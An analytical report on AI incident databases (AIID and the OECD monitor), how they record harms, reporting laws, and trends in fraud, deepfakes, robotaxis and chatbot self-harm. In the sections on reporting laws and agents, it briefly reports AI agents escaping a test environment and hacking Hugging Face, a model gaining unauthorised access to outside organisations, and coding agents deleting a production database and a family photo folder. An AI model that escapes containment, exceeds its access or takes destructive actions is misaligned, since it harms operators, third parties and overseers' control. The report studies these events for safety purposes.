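# What AI incident databases reveal about which AI catastrophe may come first

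## What are the AI incident databases, and what do they leave out?

AI incident databases are public collections of reports about events in which an AI system reportedly caused or contributed to harm. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which people edit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which software compiles from the news for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Their entries range from fatal car crashes to a faked video of a surgeon recommending a parasite cure. Engineers and regulators can use them to avoid repeating known failures. A more ambitious use would be to try to predict, from the smaller harms on record, which large one may come first.

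In this report, a catastrophe is one event or linked series of events that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come from a 2025 California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is narrower in other respects. It covers only "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A steering fault in a fleet of driverless buses that killed 60 people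 would probably fall outside the Californian definition, but it would count as a catastrophe here.

### Origins and definitions

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, launched the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2020 with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no shared record of them. A few people kept lists on Google Docs and GitHub, but anyone with a specific concern had to page through the links.

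McGregor modeled the AIID on databases in two other industries, aviation and computer security. Aviation authorities record accidents, and incidents that raised the risk of one, in a shared database. McGregor partly credits this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Computer security has a public list of software flaws, which then held 141,076 entries, each with a fixed number that everyone can cite. The AIID adopted the same kind of numbering. McGregor also saw that the comparison with aviation is imperfect, because aircraft accidents share a well-defined setting while AI can be used in any setting. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database.

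The OECD came to AI incidents through policy work. In January 2023 it formalised an expert group to develop a common way of reporting them and a monitor, the AIM, which entered its first phase that year. McGregor and his colleague Kevin Paeth contributed to the group's definitions, according to UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology*. Even so, the two projects define an incident differently.

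The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which counts as an incident because only luck and circumstance prevented a collision. Harm need only be alleged, so a lawsuit is enough, even without a verdict.

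The OECD's definition requires actual harm. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, put it, an incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
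- harm to property, communities or the environment

A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so, including a near miss. A "serious incident" involves a death or something comparably grave, such as serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A "disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. This last definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so it doesn't match the Californian thresholds exactly. A crash that killed 60 people in a large, well-equipped city might be only a serious incident, while a long blackout in a small town might be a disaster without reaching either threshold.

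### How an event becomes an entry

On 2 September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam. The group had allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million, about $28 million. The case is incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database (AIID). A contributor submits a link, in this case to a Taiwanese news story, and an editor either creates a new incident or adds the report to an existing one. The AIID lists this report under 14 November, ten weeks after the indictment. A simple count of incidents treats the whole case, with its more than 20,000 alleged victims, as one incident, the same as a single faked advertisement.

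Few people submit incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents. The AI Incident Database's leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the collection, against 93 for the next named contributor. A change in his reading habits or free time could therefore visibly change the totals.

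The AIM handles far more material with far less human judgement. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news-intelligence platform called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. The AIM keeps the clusters with AI-related tags, roughly 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the AIM uses the most common label. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles, compares the result with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and determines whether to merge it with any of them.

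The software sometimes fails to merge articles about the same event. In early December 2026 the price of Bitcoin fell below $50,000 on fears that AI would break the cryptography behind it. The front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* then showed two hazards dated 4 December, one titled "AI and Quantum Computing Fears Trigger Bitcoin Market Crash" and the other "AI-Driven Cryptography Fears Trigger Bitcoin Sell-Off". The software also stops adding articles to an event after four days, and the OECD warns that later ones will probably become a separate event. Lawsuits, verdicts and trend pieces often appear months or years afterwards, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so a much-discussed harm can split into several entries.

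The labels are also loose. One entry that week described an attempt to defraud an 81-year-old Taiwanese man with AI-generated photographs. Bank staff and police stopped it before he lost any money, so it was a near miss, which the OECD defines as a hazard, but the software labelled it an incident. The entries labelled as hazards included a speech by the head of MI6, a warning from Bill Gates to the US Congress and Elon Musk's timetable for driverless cars. The OECD's subtitle for the AIM, "automated media discourse monitor", seems accurate, because it tracks news coverage of AI harm and the harm itself only indirectly.

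By mid-November 2026 the AIID had reached incident number 1828. The AIM showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December. This more than tenfold difference reflects method more than thoroughness. Hazards made up over a third of the AIM's 14,530 entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in the spring, and an unknown number of entries are duplicates. In November 2024 the AIM replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models, and the OECD has been relabelling the earlier entries to match.

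### Six filters

Both collections rely on published information. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The database must then capture the report, and the report must fall within its scope.

On 9 November 2026, the first day of a public trial, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall, but nobody was hurt. The passengers noticed at once, and people immediately suspected the driving software because the trial was meant to test it, although the cause was still under investigation. The city posted a notice on its website giving the time, the place and who was aboard. A contributor found the notice, and because a collision plainly fits the definition of an incident, the crash was recorded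 as incident 1825 within a week.

The other case, a hypothetical one from Mengesha and colleagues, is a credit-scoring model that marks down everyone in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each applicant sees only one refusal, so they cannot detect the pattern, and few would know that a model made the decision. The lender may keep the scores but has no reason to record them as harm, let alone disclose it, and no single applicant has the money to sue. Without a lawsuit or a news story, neither database has anything to record. Even if a story appeared, editors would struggle to record a diffuse disadvantage with no date and no named victim as one numbered event. The lender eventually replaces the model, and the harm to perhaps thousands of people is never recorded.

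An event has to pass all six filters to reach the database, so modest differences in the chance of passing each one multiply. Suppose one kind of harm has a 90% chance at each filter and another has 50%. About 53% of the first kind would reach the database, but under 2% of the second. Nobody knows the real percentages, but these illustrate how a record can be badly lopsided even if no single step is very unfair. Atherton told Booth (2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*) that all the world's reporting captures "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI has harmed.

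Even when a harm is recorded in a database, its entry may not convey its scale or duration. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families, some of whom lost children to foster care. The scandal has a single entry, though it is hard to say when it began or whether it has ended. A US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents also has a single entry.

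Most of these biases would not keep an AI failure that killed hundreds of people in a day out of the databases, though people might dispute whether AI caused it. The AIID's incident 3 is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which killed hundreds, and McGregor noted that people disagree about how far technology or human factors were to blame. The more serious gap is in precursors, small events that remove some of the safeguards between normal operation and a disaster. There is no victim to report a failed attempt to build a weapon with a chatbot's help, or a model that evades its controls inside a laboratory. People who know about such events usually have a reason to keep quiet. Attackers do not announce their failures, and governments suppress some terrorism cases for national security. The databases therefore probably hold few of the events that would be most useful for forecasting a catastrophe.

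### What the law adds

Mandatory reporting could fill part of that gap, because developers would have to disclose incidents even if no journalist asked about them. But the laws passed so far apply to few companies and make very little information public.

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report them to the EU's AI Office. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Office has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Article 73 requires reports on "high-risk" systems to go to national authorities. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules on which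 it depends, so it is doubtful how far Article 73 binds anyone in practice. No authority has a mandate to combine or publish the reports made under the two articles. Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily consider serious.

California's SB 53 is also in force. It requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise applies to a handful of frontier developers and covers catastrophic harms,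 security breaches and loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot readily stop. Illinois has since enacted a frontier-AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that take actions with little human direction, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That summer, an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These incidents look like precursors that a reporting law ought to catch, but Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI case. The reason seems to be that the statute counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury,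 and counts a model's deception of its developer only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it.

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to the EU's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

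Little of what companies file will reach the databases. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, omitting anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The RAISE Act does not require public disclosure. The public record of events inside AI laboratories still depends on what companies choose to announce, or on outsiders who notice that they have been affected. Incident 1828 became public because Epoch AI, a research group, published an account of agents that had attempted exploits on its website while another organisation was testing them for safety.

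## Which reported harms are growing, and which have been the most severe?

Both databases show a steep rise in reported AI harm. The AI Index, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), takes most of its incident figures from the AI Incident Database (AIID). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Stanford HAI, 2025) lists 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from 2023, for which *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives a figure of 149. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) lists 362 for 2025, up another 55%. No year before 2022 had reached 100.

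The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) records many more incidents than the AIID. In January 2026 alone it recorded 435, not counting hazards, which is more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025. January was a peak, and the six-month average was 326 a month.

But news about AI has also grown. On the AIM's front page, the OECD says that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". In a conference talk in January, the OECD (2026) described the rate of incidents among all AI-related events as stable. The two statements differ slightly, perhaps because they cover different periods, but according to both, incidents are not taking up a growing share of AI coverage.

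### Why the totals keep changing

The AIID should now list more than 233 incidents for 2024, because editors date each event by when it happened and often add it years later. Between November 2025 and July 2026, they added at least 19 events from 2024, including a series of Croatian and Bulgarian adverts with faked doctors. Both Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warn that past years' totals change for this reason.

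The 2026 AI Index still gives 233 for 2024, so it appears to use each year's total from soon after the year ended. This seems the fairer comparison, because late reports have had about the same time to arrive for both years. Comparing an updated total for 2024 with a new one for 2025 would understate the growth. The AIM's older counts change for a different reason, the OECD's relabelling of entries from before November 2024.

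The AIID is also growing faster. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), a quarterly review by the database's lead editor, covers 101 incidents added between August and October 2025. The next three roundups cover 108, 109 and 148. By mid-November 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1828, so editors had added up to 210 more in three and a half months. That is up to about 60 a month, compared with 34 a year earlier. Some of this growth comes from new events and some from editors searching harder for old ones, but the totals don't show how much comes from each.

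### What editors added in 2026

Atherton sorts each batch by theme. The table compares his spring roundup, for February to April 2026, with his summer one, for May to July. His themes changed slightly between the two, so some rows combine categories or match them only roughly.

| Theme | February–April | May–July |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political fakes and influence campaigns | 16 | 25 |
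| Errors in court filings, journalism and official documents | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, likeness and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbots, self-harm and violence | 9 | 11 |
| Policing and other institutional decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Other | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Entries for political fakes rose by more than half in three months, but Atherton warns that the clusters "partly reflect what was researched and processed". After seeing reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election, he read the local press and worked backwards through earlier cases. Fourteen of the 25 political entries in the summer batch come from Kosovo. Without them there would be 11, fewer than in the spring.

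The jump in physical systems calls for similar caution. Atherton names autonomous vehicles as another cluster. At least nine of the 18 entries concern robotaxis, and several of those events date from 2025.

### Deliberate misuse

The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers a longer period and applies the same categories throughout. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the tracker uses a language model to classify each AIID incident from the attached reports. The model labels the cause by whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. It also assigns the incident to one of seven domains, such as discrimination or malicious use, and to one of 24 narrower categories. Finally, it assigns a risk level under the EU's AI Act and rates the incident's severity for each of several kinds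 of harm.

MIT finds that the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused by people rather than by AI systems. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share each year. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. The share that MIT attributes to AI systems lacking capability or robustness has fallen.

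The language models are also best at classifying cause. MIT tested eight models on ten incidents, and all eight agreed with the consensus of two expert reviewers more often than the reviewers had agreed with each other before reaching that consensus. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but the result gives some reason to trust the finding on intent.

Capability failures can grow in number even as their share of incidents falls. If they had made up 30% of the 149 incidents in 2023 and 20% of the 362 in 2025, their number would still have risen from about 45 to about 72. Fraud may also be easier to find than other harms, because faked adverts are public and fact-checkers often write about them.

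OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) analyzes the AIM's data in a similar way. It groups the news into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and separates themes whose share of coverage is increasing from those with intermittent or declining coverage. Because these are also shares, a "declining" theme could still have more incidents each year. Themes with intermittent coverage may return to the news after a quiet period.

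### Domain by domain

The evidence of real growth is strongest for fraud. It is the largest theme in Atherton's roundups of February, May and August 2026 and is rising in MIT's data, and Booth reported that incidents involving malicious actors had increased eightfold since 2022. Many of these scams use deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice. In a typical scam described in Atherton's winter roundup (2026), a politician or celebrity appears to endorse an investment, a social network shows the video to a large audience, and the people who respond enter a sales process that ends in a money transfer. The scammers choose faces that local people trust, such as an Albanian emergency doctor whose likeness was used to sell a "miracle" cream. One Canadian pensioner reportedly lost almost $1 million to a scheme promoted by a fake Mark Carney, the country's prime minister.

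The number of entries on synthetic sexual images barely changed between spring and summer, but it is a poor measure of the number of victims. In one entry, someone reportedly made images of at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico, and sold them online, while another entry involves a single classmate in Texas. The winter batch alone contains seven cases involving schools, as well as reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated sexualised images of adults and children in public replies.

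The evidence that political fakes are growing is weak. Booth found that reports of misinformation fell in 2025, and the summer's increase came from Kosovo. Some newer entries differ from the familiar faked speech. In Bulgaria, a network of Facebook accounts with apparently AI-generated profile pictures promoted one party's posts before an election. During the war in Iran, while rumours about Benjamin Netanyahu were spreading, people used Grok to check what was real, and it reportedly labelled a genuine video of him a deepfake.

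Harms from conversations with chatbots rose in 2025, according to Booth. The spring batch includes the death of a Californian teenager who overdosed after allegedly asking ChatGPT for guidance on drugs, and a lawsuit over a Colorado man's suicide. Five consecutive summer entries link ChatGPT to violence, including a mass shooting at Florida State University and the stabbing of three pupils in Finland. Four of the five events took place in 2025, so they do not show a surge in summer 2026. Chat logs can provide unusually direct evidence of what a model told someone, but they cannot show whether that person would have acted differently without it, which courts often have to decide.

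Most entries on vehicles and robots involve one machine and few injuries. A Waymo robotaxi drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and the water swept it away, and two delivery robots hit bus shelters in Chicago within days of each other. Fleet-wide failures seem more relevant to a catastrophe, because one fault or power cut can affect many vehicles at once. In Wuhan, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu reportedly stopped in traffic during a system failure, stranding some passengers. Waymo's cars allegedly added to gridlock in San Francisco during a power cut. The harm in both cases was modest.

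Incidents involving agents are the newest group. Atherton noticed an "uptick" in the spring, mostly of agents that destroyed data while doing ordinary work. A coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS while working on a test version, and another deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. He separates these from cyberattacks, in which a person directs the AI at a victim, as when someone reportedly manipulated Claude into helping to steal Mexican government data. The two groups together had 12 entries in the spring and 11 in the summer, but that is not good evidence that incidents have levelled off, because the summer roundup stopped at incident 1618 and Atherton notes that it missed several important agent incidents from late July.

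### The most severe entries

Ranking the entries by severity gives a very different list from ranking themes by number of entries. The MIT tracker's severity ratings are not very reliable. In the ten-incident trial, the two experts rated each case for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, which MIT calls only "fair", on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least that well, but that is a low standard. The reported tolls are a better guide to severity, provided one also considers how much of each toll is attributable to AI.

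The Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes were easily severe enough to count as an AI catastrophe, but whether AI caused them is disputed. AI's role is also in question in two entries from the summer of 2026.

Incident 1492 is a US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The AIID's title calls the strike "deadly" without qualification, but it describes the targeting system as "purportedly" AI-enabled and only "reportedly implicated". Atherton files the case among "military targeting allegations". Establishing AI's role would require knowing whether the system used AI at all, whether it proposed the school as a target, and what the people who approved the strike knew and checked. The entry doesn't answer these questions, since the AIID accepts alleged harm. AI has a more direct role in a smaller entry that arose from the strike, in which Grok and Google's Gemini reportedly misattributed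 a genuine photograph of the victims' graveyard to an unrelated disaster.

Incident 1546 concerns Google's Android earthquake alert system, which detects shaking through the motion sensors in people's phones. The system reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, and failed to send urgent warnings to millions. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people in the country, but the software's share of that toll is limited to the people a warning would have saved, and their number is very hard to estimate. The first shock came before dawn, when most people were asleep, and even a perfect alert would have given many of them only seconds to get out. I would therefore not count the earthquake as an AI catastrophe, although it shows how much can depend on an automated safeguard.

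Financial losses are easier to attribute to AI, but they are smaller. The largest fraud with a stated total for victims' losses is incident 1256, for which Atherton lists 5,000 Swedish investors who lost 500 million kronor (roughly $50 million) to deepfake adverts. Incident 1589 concerns a reportedly AI-powered platform used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. Both amounts are less than a tenth of the $1 billion threshold. AI did only part of the work in these frauds, because people still had to talk to the victims and move the money.

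Other reported incidents affected far more people but did each of them less harm. A Japanese teenager allegedly used an AI-generated program to break into a company's systems and leak the data of 7.3 million customers. A platform called Secret Desires reportedly left nearly two million sensitive images exposed online.

Incident 1268, which alleges that Meta's automated advertising systems enabled fraud on a large scale, may be the entry most likely to pass $1 billion in losses. But many unconnected scammers bought the adverts, so their victims' losses count as one catastrophe only if a shared advertising system is enough to make thousands of separate frauds a linked series.

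## Does a growing number of reports mean growing danger?

A database can gain entries faster for three reasons. AI systems may do more harm each time people use them, people may use them more, or reporters and contributors may catch a larger share of the harm. Roughly:

recorded incidents = harm rate × exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for a harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is harm divided by exposure. Suppose robotaxis crash ten times per million miles and drive 50 million miles a year, and 2% of their crashes reach a database. The database would gain ten entries that year. The next year it would gain 20 if the cars crashed twice as often per mile, if they drove twice as far, or if contributors reported 4% of the crashes, and a reader couldn't tell from the count alone which had happened.

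"Danger" can also mean either the rate of harm or the total amount. A passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi should care about the rate. Someone asking when AI will first cause a catastrophe should care more about the total, because a fleet that is safer per mile may still have more chances to go badly wrong if it drives more miles.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues, who described the six filters, borrow their method from epidemiology, which also has to work from incomplete case reports and populations of unknown size. An analyst begins with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For example, "How many crashes involving injury or property damage do self-driving cars have per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year?" is precise enough to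 answer, while "Are self-driving cars getting more dangerous?" is too vague.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods. Direct measurements are best. Without them, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains. Otherwise the two trends lead to one of four verdicts:

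| Verdict | Harm rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat |

If either trend is too uncertain, the verdict is "unclassifiable". The analyst also gives each estimate a margin of error. A margin of 1.5 means that the true figure probably lies between two-thirds of the estimate and 1.5 times the estimate. A program draws many random values within these margins and calculates what percentage of them lead to each verdict. The analyst chooses the margins by judgement, so the percentages are less exact than they look.

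### Self-driving cars

US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The number reported nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Most of these crashes damaged property rather than injuring people.

Nobody publishes the miles for the same two calendar years, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated them. For 2024, they drew straight lines between the yearly running totals from an industry association, which reported 70 million miles by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. This gave about 57 million miles for the year. For 2025, they used announcements from Waymo, the largest operator, which reached its 100 millionth driverless mile in July 2025 and its 200 millionth in February 2026. Those dates imply about 170 million by the end of 2025. Assuming that Waymo accounts for a little under 60% of the industry's miles, they estimated an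 industry total of about 300 million. Subtracting the miles from before 2025 left about 187 million for the year.

Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 (537 crashes in 57 million miles) to 5.5 (1,021 crashes in 187 million miles), while the miles driven more than tripled. The verdict is "mitigating", with a 91% probability.

Waymo's share is the least reliable input. It is the average of Waymo's share of the association's mileage (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%), which are a poor guide to miles. But the estimated rate falls from 2024 to 2025 with either figure. The 2025 rate would be about 7.5 using 68% and about 4.4 using 49%. If the 2024 estimate is right, the rate rose only if the industry drove fewer than about 108 million miles in 2025.

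The crash counts are more reliable, although two companies sometimes report the same crash. The comparison also assumes that the reporting rules were equally strict in both years. If regulators had let companies leave out more minor crashes in 2025, the rate would have fallen even if the cars were no safer.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The same method gives a more surprising result for conversations in which US users seek support about suicide or self-harm. A reply counts as harmful if it encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

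Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching entries for 2024 in the OECD's monitor (AIM) and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, of which six were individual cases.

To estimate the true scale, they used OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to US users of all chatbots gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's charts grading its models' replies in difficult conversations of this kind, they estimated that about 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. Conversations with harmful replies would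 then have risen from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while their share of all such conversations fell from 60% to about 33%.

The verdict is again "mitigating", but with a probability of only 59%. The whole fall in the rate comes from OpenAI's grading of its own models, extended to every other chatbot. If OpenAI's models handled two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and other companies' chatbots had not improved at all, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 42%. The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI graded replies to unusually challenging conversations. The trend may also differ for teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases, because many of them use companion apps designed to agree with the user.

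### Checking the AIID against compulsory reports

California offers a rare chance to check a database against a fuller record. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AIID's entries on self-driving vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025. The paper gives this period as 85 months, although its dates span only 74.

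The AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once using the AIID and once using the California data. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7% agreement, given how common each phase was. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the classifications achieved, was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

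This test is somewhat harsh on the AIID. Its entries include incidents outside California and incidents involving Tesla cars with a human supervising, so the two records would differ even if both were complete. More than half of the months also had no AIID entry, which makes a high correlation hard to achieve. But many other kinds of AI harm have just as few entries, and people still read trends into them.

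Incident counts based on news coverage can miss a fall in collisions, as happened with the robotaxi company Cruise. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her, and the company suspended operations. Cruise's collisions in California's records fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. Over the following six months, vehicle incidents in the AIID rose slightly, though the rise was not statistically significant.

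The authors had more success when they read the entries. From the reports, they identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023. Two of these events match important shifts in the collision data. I put limited weight on this because they do not describe a blinded test, and anyone who follows the industry already knows its history. They also acknowledge that they found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

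### The deepfake shift

No state agency counts deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues could not check the AIID's 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 against a similar record. They predicted the number of incidents each month from the supply of deepfake tools, Google searches for "deepfake" and a trend over time, then measured how far the actual number was above or below the prediction. An algorithm that looks for lasting changes in a series found one in March 2022. For the next 43 months, the gap averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean.

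The result depends heavily on the measure of exposure, which counts GitHub stars for eight open-source deepfake tools and halves the weight of each star every 24 months. Stars are bookmarks that users give to projects on the code-sharing site. They reflect programmers' interest in a tool but do not measure how many fakes people make with it or how many people see those fakes. They also exclude commercial services.

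The date of the main break also changes with the method. A sensitivity check with the same 24-month setting put it in September 2021, and shorter settings put it in February 2022. When the algorithm could find more breaks, the large rise began in January 2023, and the excess returned almost to its average in February 2025. By then the AIID was recording 13 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever, but the number of stars had grown too. Whether the shift lasted therefore depends partly on whether stars are a good measure of exposure.

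The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. Both tools may date from 2023, which would put the supposed cause after its effect, so their release dates need checking. The raw counts also fit a 2023 break better. The AIID recorded fewer than one deepfake incident a month from October 2021 to December 2022, and nearly seven a month over the following two years. It seems safe to conclude that reported deepfakes became much more common, but not that the harm rate jumped in March 2022.

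### Fraud and cyberattacks

Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure, because criminals do not report their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues found 13 AIID entries for deepfake investment scams in the US in 2024 and 21 in 2025. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. About 4,400 of them mentioned AI, and those complainants lost $632 million.

That is roughly 200 complaints for every AIID entry. The two are not strictly comparable, since one entry can cover a campaign with thousands of victims, and a complaint that mentions AI may not involve a deepfake. But the FBI's figure is probably far too low, because it only counts cases where victims noticed the AI and mentioned it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau has acknowledged its AI figures could be understated. Older surveys suggest that only about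 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation.

HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI counted 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025 across all types of crime, with losses of nearly $893 million. The bureau had never published an AI section before, so these figures can't show a trend. Complaints about investment fraud as a whole rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many scam attempts Americans faced in either year. Mengesha and colleagues therefore call the question unclassifiable. They guess that attempts grew faster than losses, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting the scams.

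They also abstain on AI-enabled cyberattacks against financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. The AIID had one matching entry for the year to October 2024 and two for the next. In the best outside source, the telecoms company Verizon's yearly survey of data breaches, confirmed breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but those at large firms fell from 117 to 50. The fall probably reflects changes in who supplied data to Verizon, and the size of the firm is unknown in most cases. Verizon does not separate breaches by whether the attackers used AI.

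Exposure is even harder to measure because it should include every failed and undetected attack. Large firms must disclose breaches but can often deal with failed attacks privately, so nearly all the incidents Verizon recorded at large firms were breaches. The authors think attacks per firm probably increased, but without knowing by how much, they could not tell whether attacks had become more likely to succeed.

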